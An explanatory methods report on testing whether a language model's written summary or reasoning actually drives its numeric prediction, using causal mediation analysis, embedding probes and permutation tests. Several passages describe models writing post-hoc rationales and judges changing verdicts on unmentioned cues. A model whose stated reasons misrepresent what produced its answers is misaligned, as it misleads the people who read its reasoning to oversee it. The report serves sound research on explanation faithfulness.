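# Testing whether a language model uses the descriptions it writes when it predicts a number

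## The question and what would count as an answer

Before a language model predicts a number for something, such as a person's stress, an essay's quality or a gene's activity, it often describes the case in words. The number may not depend on this description, though people tend to assume it does. The model might have given the same number after writing something quite different, or nothing. Testing whether the model uses the description takes experiments, and most of their logic comes from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the routes by which a cause produces its effect.

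This example simplifies a task from *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025). A person rates twenty statements about themselves on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement is about having frequent mood swings, and another is about doing chores right away. A language model receives the twenty answers and writes a short personality summary (an anxious, conscientious person who avoids crowds, for example). It then predicts the person's score, say 27, on a stress questionnaire that runs from 0 to 40.

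The twenty answers are the input, X. The summary is the description, M, for "mediator", the statistical term for a variable between a cause and its effect. The 27 is the prediction, Y. The person's real stress score is the outcome, which hardly matters here because we can't tell from a prediction's accuracy whether the model used its description.

The difficulty starts with how language models write. They produce one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare this to a person at a whiteboard whose memory vanishes every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. When the time comes to write the number, the board holds both the twenty answers and the summary, and nothing forces the writer to use both. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026),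 in *CASE*, put the same point as a formula, which in the present notation reads:

p(M, Y | X) = p(M | X) · p(Y | X, M)

The last factor still contains X. If it were p(Y | M), the answers could affect the number only through the summary, but nothing guarantees this in an ordinary language model.

### How the description and the number can be related

In a causal chain, the answers affect the summary and the summary affects the predicted number. Replacing the summary with one of a calm person, while keeping the twenty answers unchanged, would then lower the prediction.

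In a common-cause arrangement, the answers affect the summary and the predicted number separately. A high rating for mood swings makes the model more likely to write "anxious" in the summary and, by another route, raises the number. The summary and the number agree because both depend on the same answers, so swapping the summary for a different one doesn't change the prediction.

In the post-hoc arrangement, the model has in effect settled on 27 before it writes the summary, even though the number comes last on the page, and it writes the summary to fit. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines post-hoc reasoning as steps "retroactively constructed to rationalize a predetermined answer". As with a pure common cause, swapping the summary does not change the number. But if the model had settled on 12, it would have written a more positive summary of the same twenty answers, which a pure common cause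 does not predict.

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) sorted models' written reasoning into similar causal types, and Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) extended the work to newer models in *Correlation or Causation*. Both papers treat the causal chain as the ideal. Fu and colleagues group the post-hoc case with the common cause, because in both the text explains an answer it did not produce. Separating them is useful because different experiments detect them.

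Real models mix these arrangements, and the mixture changes with the task. Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's written working with random reasoning. Its accuracy on nine-digit addition only fell from 99.8% to 99.4%, so its answers there barely depended on the working. On three-digit multiplication, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0%. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, did need its working for addition, where the same replacement cut its accuracy from 99.6% to 27.8%. A result for one model on one task is therefore weak evidence about other models or tasks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, suggest that written reasoning may matter more on hard problems than on easy ones. Predicting a stress score from twenty ratings may not be hard for a language model, which is one reason to doubt that the prediction depends on the summary.

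### Total, direct and indirect effect

Measuring the routes starts with a change in the input. Let x₀ be a set of answers in which the person disagrees that they have frequent mood swings, and let x₁ be the same set with that answer switched to "agree". Let M₀ and M₁ be the summaries the model writes for x₀ and x₁. Y(x, m) is the number the model gives when its context contains answers x and summary m. Because models sample their words partly at random, each term below is an average over many runs.

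- Total effect = Y(x₁, M₁) − Y(x₀, M₀)
- Direct effect = Y(x₁, M₀) − Y(x₀, M₀)
- Indirect effect = Y(x₀, M₁) − Y(x₀, M₀)

The definitions follow *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013). The direct effect is how much the prediction changes when the answers change but the old summary stays, and the indirect effect is how much it changes when the summary changes but the old answers stay. Suppose the model predicts 14 with the old answers and summary and 22 with the new ones, a total effect of 8. With the new answers and the old summary it predicts 17, so the direct effect is 3. With the old answers and the new summary it predicts 19, so the indirect effect is 5, and most of that one rating's influence comes through the summary.

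The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only if the two routes do not interact. Suppose the model uses an anxious summary only when the answers support it, and so predicts 15, not 19, for the old answers with the new summary. The indirect effect is now 1 and the direct effect is still 3, so they sum to 4, half of the total effect. Pearl shows that the simple sum holds in linear systems but not in general. One remedy is to measure the summary's contribution after the answers have changed, as Y(x₁, M₁) − Y(x₁, M₀), which is 22 − 17 = 5. Adding the direct effect of 3 then gives the total of 8.

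The indirect effect is 1 or 5, depending on which version of it is used. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2019) treats this disagreement as evidence that the question assumes the total effect splits into two parts that do not interact, rather than as a flaw. For a researcher who assumes there is a direct effect and wants to know whether there is also a mediated one, the paper recommends the version that gives 5 here.

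Nobody can observe these crossed conditions in people. Nguyen and colleagues use the example of a college preparation course that works partly by raising students' self-awareness. No student can take the course and also have the self-awareness they would have had without it. With a language model, a researcher can create the crossed conditions by pasting the old summary under the new answers and running the model again. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) makes this point about neural networks in general, and *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies the method to written reasoning as the mediator between problem and answer.

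Here M means only the visible words of the model's summary, because those are what people read and rely on. As the model processes those words, it computes internal states that also carry information from the twenty answers above. Wang and colleagues count influence through those states as part of the route through the reasoning, but this report does not.

### Four claims that get run together

Someone who says that the summary "explains" the 27 could mean any of these:

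1. The description is accurate: it fits the person's answers.
2. It is sufficient: a reader who had only the description could predict the number.
3. It changes the number: with a different description, the model would have predicted something else.
4. Its stated reasons are the ones that change the number.

An accurate description may not be sufficient to predict the number. "Keeps a tidy house and finishes chores promptly" may fit the answers perfectly without telling a reader whether the stress score is 8 or 30. Accuracy is also easy to confuse with plausibility, which is an even weaker standard. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with the standard distinction between a plausible explanation, which satisfies a human reader, and a faithful one, which reflects how the model got its answer.

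A description can also be sufficient for a prediction without affecting it. For example, correct working for a sum lets any reader finish the sum, yet GPT-4 gave nearly the same answers when its working was random. The ERASER benchmark, an early test of explanations for language-processing models, has a model predict from the extracted rationale alone. This is a good test of whether the rationale holds enough information, but it can't show whether a model given the full input would use the rationale.

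A description can also change the number for reasons other than the ones it gives. In the crudest case, answer leakage, the summary ends with "overall stress probably in the high twenties", and the model can copy that phrase and ignore everything about worry and mood. Swapping the summary would then change the prediction a great deal, even though the personality content had no effect. Levy and colleagues imagine a subtler case, a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, a sequence from counting problems) but adds ten to every value it writes down and subtracts ten when it reads the value back. Its notes run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. The result depends on these notes, but anyone who takes them at face value misreads every one. Similarly, the length of the questionnaire summary or its gloomy tone could change the prediction, while the reader credits the sentence about mood swings.

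In this report, a description is faithful if the prediction depends on its content, so we need to establish the fourth claim. That claim can hold even if the first does not. For example, the model might misread an answer, describe a calm person as a worrier, and raise its prediction because of that description. The description would be faithful even though it is wrong about the person. Barez and colleagues face the same issue with their four requirements for a faithful explanation: the steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, no critical cause may be missing, and the reasoning must be sound. They then concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly.

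Completeness is a separate requirement. A summary can change the predicted number for the reasons it states while much of the input's influence bypasses it. Wang and colleagues reserve the word "faithful" for cases where the input has no direct effect on the prediction. That is a useful ideal, but a yes-or-no standard doesn't measure how much of the input's influence went through the text, which is what most people want to know.

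### Embeddings, components and probes

Most attempts to answer the question begin by turning descriptions into numbers. A text encoder, separate from the language model under study, converts each description into an embedding, a list of often hundreds of numbers that represents it as a point in space. Descriptions with similar content are close together, so those of two anxious people should be near each other even if they share few words. Ratkovic (2025), in *Large Language Models for Statistical Inference*, criticizes researchers for usually treating embeddings as fixed quantities in their statistics and neglecting the uncertainty in them.

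A thousand summaries give a thousand points. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction is a component, and a summary's score on it is how far along that direction the summary lies. A few components can account for much of the variation. In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024), five principal factors accounted for 74.3% of the variance in how language models describe personality, and they resembled the five traits that psychologists already use. Researchers have to label the components themselves, though, and one they call "calm to anxious" may just as well run from short summaries to long ones.

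A probe is a simple statistical model, typically a linear regression, that predicts Y from a list of numbers. The usual measure of its success is held-out R², the share of the variance in Y that it explains on cases it was not fitted to. How to interpret a high R² depends on where the list of numbers comes from.

An embedding probe has access only to the text of M, through its embedding, so success is evidence for the second claim, that the summary contains enough to predict the number. The language model that produced the 27 never receives the embedding.

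A hidden-state probe reads a language model's activations, the internal values the model computes as it processes text. A researcher can take activations from any point, including before the summary begins, and test whether the number the model will predict can already be decoded from them. However, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that decoding a feature from a model's internals does not guarantee that the feature plays a causal role in the model's output.

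### Who needs the answer

The tests described here can show only whether the model used its summary, and finding out whether people work the way the summary says takes evidence about people. Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents are tempted to read the summary as a psychological explanation, for example that a person is stressed because they worry. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that predicting what people choose and writing a plausible rationale are both weaker achievements than explaining a decision. Even text that is faithful to the model's computation may be wrong about the person.

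The question also has a more practical side for teachers and companies that grade with language models. A student who revises an essay to address a model's comments expects the mark that follows them to change. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added superficial cues, such as a text's source, to prompts that asked models to compare two texts. The models often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue, and the shifts were larger for creative writing than for factual answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a similar check, which keeps the texts fixed, varies the irrelevant cues, and tests whether the rankings and explanations stay the same.

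The question also matters to people who read a model's reasoning in order to oversee it. If the reasoning does not drive the behaviour, a transcript that shows no problems is weak reassurance. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that this reasoning is a true account of what the model computes. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did so.

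## Correlating embedding components with predictions, step by step

To test whether a model's summaries matter for its stress scores, researchers usually start by embedding the summaries and checking whether their positions in embedding space correlate with the scores. This is easy to do because it requires no access to the model's internals and no experiments on the text. A positive result shows only that the summaries contain information about the predictions, and it can easily be spurious, because an embedding has so many dimensions that a researcher can fit almost any set of numbers with it.

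### Collecting and cleaning the texts

Suppose a researcher has answers from 200 people and runs the model five times on each person's answers, which gives 1,000 summaries and 1,000 predictions. Each prediction has to come from the same run as its summary, because if the researcher asks for the summary in one conversation and the number in another, the number can't have depended on that summary, however strong the correlation.

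The researcher should also keep everything the model writes between the answers and the number, including any reasoning that users don't normally see. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran panels of language models through the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a quantity, explain their estimates, read a digest of the panel's views and revise. One task asked for the average ransom after a successful cyberattack. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. Four of the five panelists played by Claude Opus 4.1 multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. This step appears in their reasoning traces, but their written rationales mention only things like "modest increases", so an embedding of the rationales would have missed the choice that most affected the estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to remove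 the ambiguity about whether to count victims who don't pay, the panel's median first estimate for the least capable attackers' AI rose from $175,000 to $575,000.

A model's full reasoning is sometimes unavailable. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, studied the reasoning of five models, but only two returned all of it. The other three returned summaries generated by their providers, and 13% of GPT-5.2's responses contained only encrypted reasoning. Correlating a model's predictions with a provider's summaries means using text that did not exist when the model made those predictions.

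Next, the researcher deletes digits and verdicts to keep the probe from succeeding through the most obvious answer leakage, though subtler leakage needs separate tests. Ma and colleagues also deleted every word that appeared in the prompt, leaving only words the model had introduced. In the questionnaire example, this would remove "mood swings", which the model could have copied from the input, but leave "moody".

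Cleaning the text can also remove meaning. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) removed common function words before embedding, using a standard list from the Natural Language Toolkit. That list includes "does" and "not", so "does worry" and "does not worry" both become "worry". It is safer to delete only the text that could reveal the number.

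### Turning texts into scores

The choice of encoder determines which differences between texts will show up in the embeddings. Ma and colleagues used a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They split each reasoning trace into chunks of at most 254 tokens, then averaged the chunks' embeddings. Long texts need a step like this because an encoder with a length limit may otherwise drop the end of the text, where a conclusion is likely to be. Tang, Yang and Song (2025) found in *Understanding LLM Embeddings for Regression* that a larger model does not always give better regression results.

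Trying ten encoders and reporting the best one is a way of fitting noise. A researcher can instead choose one encoder in advance and use the others as a check. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025) did this when predicting brain activity from GPT-4V's descriptions of images, using one encoder in its main analysis and three more in its control analyses.

That study also averaged the embeddings of five descriptions per image, which reduces the noise from the model's random choice of words. Fong, Gui and Yang (2026), in *Modeling Story Expectations*, give a formula for how much averaging helps. If B is the variance between inputs, W is the variance between texts written for the same input, and N is the number of texts averaged, then

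reliability = B / (B + W/N)

Suppose the variance among summaries of the same person is four times the variance among different people's typical summaries (W = 4, B = 1). A single summary then has a reliability of 0.2, and an average of sixteen has a reliability of 0.8. Averaging helps test whether people with different summaries get different predictions. But it discards the differences among summaries of the same person, which are better evidence about whether the summary itself affects the prediction.

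Next, the researcher centres the embeddings by subtracting their average from each one, so that each represents how a summary differs from the typical summary. Without this step, the leading direction mostly reflects what all the summaries have in common.

### Principal components, partial least squares and ridge

Let E be the table of centred embeddings, with one row per summary, and let y be the column of centred predictions. For any direction w of length 1, Ew is the list of the summaries' scores along that direction. In this notation, the first principal component is

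w = the direction that maximizes Var(Ew)

Hua and colleagues give the equivalent matrix form. With C = EᵀE/n, where n is the number of summaries, the components are the solutions of Cw = λw, and λ is the variance of the scores along each one. The researcher keeps the first few components and fits an ordinary regression on their scores:

Y = a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₖsₖ

The main argument for this method is that it finds the components without using Y, so they can't have been fitted to chance patterns in the predictions. The scores are also uncorrelated with one another in the data used to find the components, which makes each coefficient easier to interpret.

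But the directions in which summaries vary most may have nothing to do with stress. Suppose the summaries vary in only two independent ways, length (standard deviation 3) and anxious wording (standard deviation 1). The predictions correlate 0.6 with anxious wording and not at all with length. PCA puts length first, so a researcher who keeps only the first component will conclude that the text doesn't predict the number.

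Partial least squares avoids this by using Y to choose the direction:

w = the direction that maximizes Cov(Ew, y)², which is proportional to Eᵀy

To build the first component, the method weights each embedding dimension by its covariance with the predictions. It builds each later component the same way, using what remains after the earlier ones are removed. In the example, the first component captures anxious wording. The method often needs fewer components than PCA to reach the same accuracy.

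It still favors directions with a large spread, because covariance grows with spread as well as with correlation. Suppose length happens to correlate 0.1 with the predictions in this sample. Its weight is then 0.3 (0.1 × 3), compared with 0.6 for anxious wording (0.6 × 1). But length varies three times as much, so it contributes more to the differences in scores, 0.9 (0.3 × 3) compared with 0.6 (0.6 × 1). A researcher who reads the texts with the highest and lowest scores could easily label this component "long to short".

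Ridge regression skips the components and uses the whole embedding. It chooses the weights b that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, α, times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is

b = (EᵀE + αI)⁻¹Eᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. Without the penalty, an embedding with more dimensions than there are summaries would usually allow infinitely many perfect fits.

Ridge is closely related to PCA regression, which keeps some principal components in full and drops the rest. Ridge keeps them all and multiplies each coefficient by v/(v + α), where v is the sum of squared scores on that component. With α = 100, components whose v is 400, 100 and 4 keep 80%, 50% and about 4% of their coefficients, so a weak but relevant component still contributes to the prediction.

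Ridge regression is the best default for measuring how much the whole text predicts, but its weights are spread over hundreds or thousands of dimensions and are hard to describe. PCA is better for testing a few directions that a reader can name. Partial least squares is useful for exploration if the researcher tests its findings on new cases. These methods can also be combined. *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing* (2026) reduced its embeddings with PCA to save computation, then fitted a ridge regression.

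PCA requires choosing how many components to keep. Fong and colleagues plotted the variance of each component in descending order and stopped just before the bend in the curve, which gave five components in one dataset and three in another. This rule doesn't use Y, which protects against overfitting but can discard a low-variance component that helps predict Y. The alternative is to choose the number of components that best predicts Y, using only the data on which the probe is fitted.

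### How a probe can succeed by chance

When a researcher fits a probe on k components of pure noise to n cases, its expected R² on those same cases is k/(n − 1). With 50 components and 100 descriptions, that is 50/99, or about 0.51, so the probe appears to explain half the variance in the predictions even though the components are unrelated to them.

Adjusted R², a standard correction for the number of predictors, averages zero in this example. It doesn't correct for directions chosen using Y. If the embeddings were 3,072 columns of independent noise, a single partial least squares component fitted to 100 descriptions would reach an in-sample R² of about 0.97, and adjusting for one predictor would barely change it. Real embeddings have more structure, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the in-sample R² still isn't evidence of a relationship with Y.

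The remedy is to test on cases that played no part in the fitting. In fivefold cross-validation, the researcher splits the cases into five parts, fits the probe on four, predicts the fifth, and repeats until every part has had its turn. Held-out R² compares the errors with those from always guessing the mean:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ŷ is the probe's prediction of Y and ȳ is the mean of Y. The result is negative when the probe predicts worse than the mean. Every step that uses Y must use only the four fitting parts, including choosing the partial least squares directions, setting the ridge penalty and selecting any components. It is good practice to compute the centring and the principal components from those parts too.

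All five summaries of the same person must stay in the same part. If the researcher assigns the 1,000 summaries to parts at random, a summary in the test part has about a 99.8% chance of having at least one of the other four summaries of that person in the fitting parts. These summaries describe the same unusual combination of traits and probably come with similar numbers, so the probe can do well by matching summaries of the same person, even if it has found nothing that holds for anyone new. The effective sample size is also closer to 200 than to 1,000, and significance tests should reflect this. Ma and colleagues took the same precaution with their datasets on teeth, keeping all the rows from one individual on the same side of the split.

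Testing components separately makes false positives more likely. If twenty components are unrelated to the predictions and the researcher tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, to 0.25% each, lowers the chance to about 5%. The number of tests should include those from every version of the analysis that the researcher tried, such as versions with different encoders, cleaning rules or numbers of components.

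A permutation test can deal with much of this at once. The researcher shuffles the predictions among the people, so that each person's summaries are paired with someone else's numbers, and runs the entire procedure again. Repeating this 999 times shows what held-out R² the procedure produces when there is no relation to find. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real result) / (1 + number of shuffles)

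If the real R² is 0.12 and seven of the 999 shuffles reach that value, p is 8/1,000, or 0.008. To test twenty components together, the researcher records the largest of the twenty correlations in each shuffle and compares the largest real correlation with those 999 values.

The shuffle must keep related data together, so with five runs per person, a person's five predictions should move as a block. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 shuffles to check whether the correlations between psychological scales in a model's answers matched those in human data. They shuffled individual correlations, but correlations that involve the same scale are not independent, so the chance distribution was probably too narrow. The match was so close (R² of 0.92 for Gemini 2.5) that shuffling whole scales would probably have led to the same conclusion.

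A small p-value makes chance an implausible explanation for the correlation. But shuffling breaks the predictions' link to both the summaries and the twenty answers, so the test can't show which of the two produced the correlation.

### Naming a component

To interpret a component that predicts the number, the researcher reads perhaps ten summaries with the highest scores on it and ten with the lowest, and looks for what separates them. It helps to include some from the middle, because the extremes can suggest a contrast that most of the summaries don't follow.

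The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If w solves the component's equation, so does −w, and software may return either. "Calm to anxious" with a coefficient of 2 is therefore the same finding as "anxious to calm" with a coefficient of −2. The sign can also flip between cross-validation parts, so averaging a component's coefficient over the parts may cancel out a real relationship. Before averaging, the researcher should align the signs and check that the components have not swapped places, which happens when two of them have similar variances.

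The largest component may reflect length, style or topic. In the study by Lorenz and Fritz, the human experts' rationales averaged 234 characters, those of Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 414, and those of GPT-5.1 averaged 736. If such texts are pooled, the first component could separate them by author. If the authors also tend to give different numbers, that component will predict the number regardless of what the rationales say. Analysing each model separately removes this problem. To control for length, the researcher can add word count to the regression and check whether the component still helps predict the number. *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing* similarly adjusted for the number of keys a participant had pressed, so that an effect of typing itself would not be mistaken for an effect of what the person typed.

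A general good-to-bad contrast is another likely candidate. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used language models' embeddings to place words on 28 scales of meaning. Three components explained 40 to 55% of the variance, and they resembled the dimensions of evaluation, potency and activity that psychologists found in people's ratings of words. Sentence encoders may well have a similar structure. A component that looks like "calm to anxious" could then be a contrast between flattering and unflattering summaries, with anxiety as one of many unflattering traits.

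The researcher can check a component's name by asking raters who know neither the scores nor the predictions to rate how anxious, flattering and long-winded new summaries are. If the anxiety ratings correlate with the component's scores more strongly than the other ratings do, the name has some support. The researcher can also embed parts of the texts separately. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* did this with the nouns, adjectives and verbs of its descriptions to test which kind of information predicted brain activity.

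### What studies of model-written text have found

Most steps of this procedure appear in published work, but none of the studies below regresses a model's predictions on the components of its own descriptions. Hua and colleagues came close. They had seven models grade thirty emails, written in Chinese by American students, on a scale from 0 to 6 and give rationales for their scores. They embedded the rationales, reduced the embeddings to two principal components and plotted each score separately, using only the cases where a model agreed with a human rater. The rationales looked scattered at a score of 1 and more tightly clustered at 5 and 6. Hua and colleagues call such methods "an important lens into the otherwise opaque reasoning processes of LLMs".

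The plots don't support a claim that strong. The study had only 108 rationales, from seven models, for the six plots, and it did not test whether position on either component predicts the score. Its similarity figures also fit poorly with its conclusion that models give reasons more like the human's when they agree with the human on the score. For six of the seven models, the rationale was on average more similar to the human's when the two scores differed by one point than when they matched.

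Ma and colleagues, who had a larger dataset, gave models a few rows of scientific data and asked them to predict a missing value, such as the shear force a structure can bear. Only some prompts named the variables. To measure how much the reasoning drew on the relevant science, the researchers embedded each reasoning trace and used a classifier, trained on traces from other random draws of the data, to predict which of nine scientific domains the trace came from. When the prompts named all the variables instead of none, the median probability the classifier gave to the correct domain rose from 0.39 to 0.84 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 0.42 to 0.89 for Qwen3.5-397B. The models' predictions also became more accurate, with median gains in R² of 0.25 and 0.17, respectively.

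The scientific reasoning may not have made the predictions better. The researchers had changed the prompts, so the variable names could have improved the reasoning and the numbers separately. Letting the models reason at length did not substantially improve accuracy, which also suggests that the models could use the names without writing anything down. Ma and colleagues claim that variable names let models draw on knowledge from their training. Their best evidence comes from another experiment, without written reasoning, in which they swapped the names of two variables and the predictions usually shifted accordingly. They say that the traces describe what models write when reasoning, not the computation behind predictions made without written reasoning.

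*From Bias to Social Epistemology* had GPT and Gemini answer General Social Survey questions in the role of different people and explain each answer in writing, then analysed the explanations with embeddings. It is similarly careful in its conclusions, treating the explanations as evidence of how models assemble them and making no claim about the models' internals.

Fong and colleagues also used principal components, but related them to human behaviour, to study whether readers' expectations about a story affect their interest in it. In a survey, 263 people read short stories and rated how much they wanted to continue. GPT-4.1-mini wrote fifty possible continuations of each chapter to represent what a reader might expect. The researchers computed the components from only the embeddings of the actual chapters, then scored the generated continuations on them.

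Adding the five expected components to a regression that already contained the current chapter's components raised R² from 0.723 to 0.724 but lowered adjusted R² from 0.628 to 0.627. The researchers suggest that the sample may have been too small for so many variables. In a larger sample of 8,399 chapters from an online reading platform, three expected components improved the fit, but only from 0.129 to 0.137 for votes per read and from 0.048 to 0.050 for comments per read.

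Individual coefficients in these regressions are hard to interpret. In the model for votes, the second component of the current chapter had a coefficient of 0.075. When the expected components were added, it rose to 0.207, while the expected version of the same component had a coefficient of −0.165. The two versions presumably overlap a great deal, so including one changes the coefficient of the other. Fong and colleagues therefore interpret their coefficients as partial associations, which depend on the other features in the model, and not as causal effects. Their result also concerns readers' interest, not a number that the language model gave. In the questionnaire example, this would be equivalent to correlating the summaries with people's real stress.

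A feature with a plain meaning did better in the survey. The researchers had a model rate how energetic each imagined continuation was, and the average rating predicted readers' interest, although it too added little to R². A researcher knows from the start what a rated or coded feature is supposed to measure, but such features can miss whatever the researcher didn't think to code.

Lorenz and Fritz applied this approach to a model's own estimates. They had GPT-5.5 label 1,862 rationales from human experts, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 for eleven patterns of reasoning, such as naming a technical limit or expressing uncertainty. They then regressed the estimates, expressed as a change from a baseline, on these labels. The panel and the task alone gave an R² of 0.271, and adding the eleven labels raised it to 0.289. Eleven columns of noise would have added about 0.4 percentage points, so the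 labels' increase of 1.8 points is very small but probably more than chance. Some of the increase may not be due to the reasoning, because the experts and models estimated each quantity for five levels of AI capability. The level could affect both the wording and the number, and the regression did not control for it.

Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the patterns describe what the panels write, "not where the number lands". One task shows how the labels could miss a difference relevant to the forecasts. The panels estimated how many criminal groups would be active if attackers had the most capable AI, and the median was 175 for the Opus panel and 27 for the GPT panel. Every second-round rationale from both panels named a non-technical limit, such as law enforcement or a saturated market, so all of them had the same label, even though the panels differed over how high the limit was.

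## Why a correlation can appear when the description is not used

Even if anxious wording in the summaries predicts the model's stress scores for new people, the twenty answers could account for the whole correlation. Adjusting statistically for the answers often fails to rule this out. A better test is to give the model the same answers many times and study only how its summaries and scores vary together.

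### Two models with the same correlation

Let X be a single number, the amount of distress in a person's twenty answers, with a variance of 1. Let m be a summary's score on the "calm to anxious" component. Two models write their summaries in the same way:

m = 0.8X + e, with Var(e) = 0.36

The term e is the part of the score that differs between summaries of the same answers. The two models get their numbers from different places:

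- Case A ignores the summary: Y = 0.8X + u, with Var(u) = 0.36
- Case B uses only the summary: Y = 0.64m + u, with Var(u) = 0.5904

Both m and Y have a variance of 1 in each case, so their correlation equals their covariance. In case A, the summary m and the number Y have only X in common, so their covariance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In case B, it is 0.64 × Var(m), which is also 0.64. If all the terms are normally distributed, m and Y have the same joint distribution in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at those two columns can't tell which case produced them, no matter how many people are in the data.

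The two cases give different correlations when X is fixed. In case A, only e and u still vary, and they are independent, so the correlation is 0. In case B, the covariance is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304. The standard deviations are 0.6 for m and about 0.859 for Y, so the correlation is 0.2304/(0.6 × 0.859), or about 0.45.

### Why adjusting for the input often fails

Adding X to the regression holds it fixed in the example because X is one number and every relationship is a straight line. Real inputs are harder to hold fixed this way. Twenty answers on a five-step scale allow about 95 trillion combinations, and a regression with one coefficient per answer removes only the separate effect of each answer. If the model writes "anxious" and raises the number mainly when a person reports both mood swings and neglected chores, some of the effect of that combination remains in the data after the adjustment.

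An essay or a photograph doesn't come with a list of variables, so researchers often adjust for its embedding. The embedding is a proxy that captures only some of what the model responds to in the input.

Let P be a proxy that correlates 0.71 with X, so that half of its variance is noise. In case A, P correlates about 0.57 with both m and Y. The partial correlation, which is what remains between m and Y after adjusting both for P, is

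(0.64 − 0.57²) / (1 − 0.57²) ≈ 0.47

A model that ignores its summary therefore shows a partial correlation of 0.47, slightly more than the 0.45 for a model that relies entirely on its summary when X itself is held fixed. Even with a better proxy, where P correlates 0.95 with X, case A still has a partial correlation of about 0.15, which would almost certainly be statistically significant in a study of 1,000 people.

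*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removed the relationship (−0.02), but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt only reduced it to 0.33. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, adjusting for the ratings left a spurious relationship 92% of the time.

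Larger samples make this error more likely, because a test is then more likely to detect the leftover correlation. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate the false positive rate for a test where it should be 5%. With 300 observations, true correlations of 0.4 and measures with a reliability of 0.8, the rate is 9%. With 30,000 observations it is 25%, even though the true correlations are only 0.2. Researchers can run a language model on more people for little money, so they can easily make this mistake on a large scale.

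### The assumption behind mediation analysis

Mediation analysis has a name for the condition that the proxy violates. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, call their version sequential ignorability. Let T be the treatment, which here means whether the model receives answers x₀ or x₁, and let C be any background characteristics that the researcher measured beforehand. The assumption has two parts:

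- Given C, the treatment is independent of the descriptions and predictions that would follow from each treatment.
- Given T and C, the mediator is independent of the predictions that would follow from each possible mediator: Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, C = c.

Random assignment of the treatment guarantees the first part. The second part requires that M and Y have no unmeasured common cause, so that the mediator is, in the paper's words, "effectively randomly assigned". It also rules out common causes that the treatment affects, even if the researcher has measured them.

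Imai and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 136 students watched a news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order version lowered students' tolerance of the Klan by an estimated 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, although the confidence interval included zero. The mediation analysis attributed 0.51 points of this drop to greater concern about public order. But the experimenters randomised only the news story, not concern about public order. Conservative students might care more about public order and also be more tolerant of the Klan, whichever story they watched.

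The data can't show whether such a common cause exists. Imai and colleagues prove that in the standard linear model, without the second part of the assumption, the data are compatible with a mediated effect of any size and either sign. They propose a sensitivity analysis based on ρ, the correlation between the unexplained parts of the mediator and the outcome, which is 0 if the assumption holds. In the Klan experiment, the estimated effect keeps its sign unless ρ is below −0.68. Ideology would probably make ρ positive, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure.

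The result would be worse in Case A, because the part of X that the proxy P misses is an unmeasured common cause of the summary and the number. A standard mediation analysis that used P in place of X would attribute 47% of the input's effect to the summary, even though the summary has no effect.

### Text as the mediator

*Text as Causal Mediators* (2021) applies this framework to language, proposing a way to estimate how a speaker's social group affects other people's responses, both directly and through separate aspects of the speaker's language. Its example is the effect of an advocate's gender on how often US Supreme Court justices interrupt. Since nobody can randomise what advocates say in court, the estimates depend on measuring everything that affects both their language and the interruptions. A weak case, for instance, could make an advocate hesitant and also prompt interruptions.

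A similar difficulty arises when language models supply the data. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, compared experts' and language models' ratings of news articles as left, centre or right. Across 1,424 articles, a more positive tone toward Donald Trump went with ratings further to the right. The estimated effect was 0.316 of a category on Llama 3.3's ratings and 0.135 on the experts'. However, Llama 3.3 had also measured the tone. If it misread an article as friendly to Trump, the same misreading could have moved its rating of that article to the right, which would inflate the estimate for that model.

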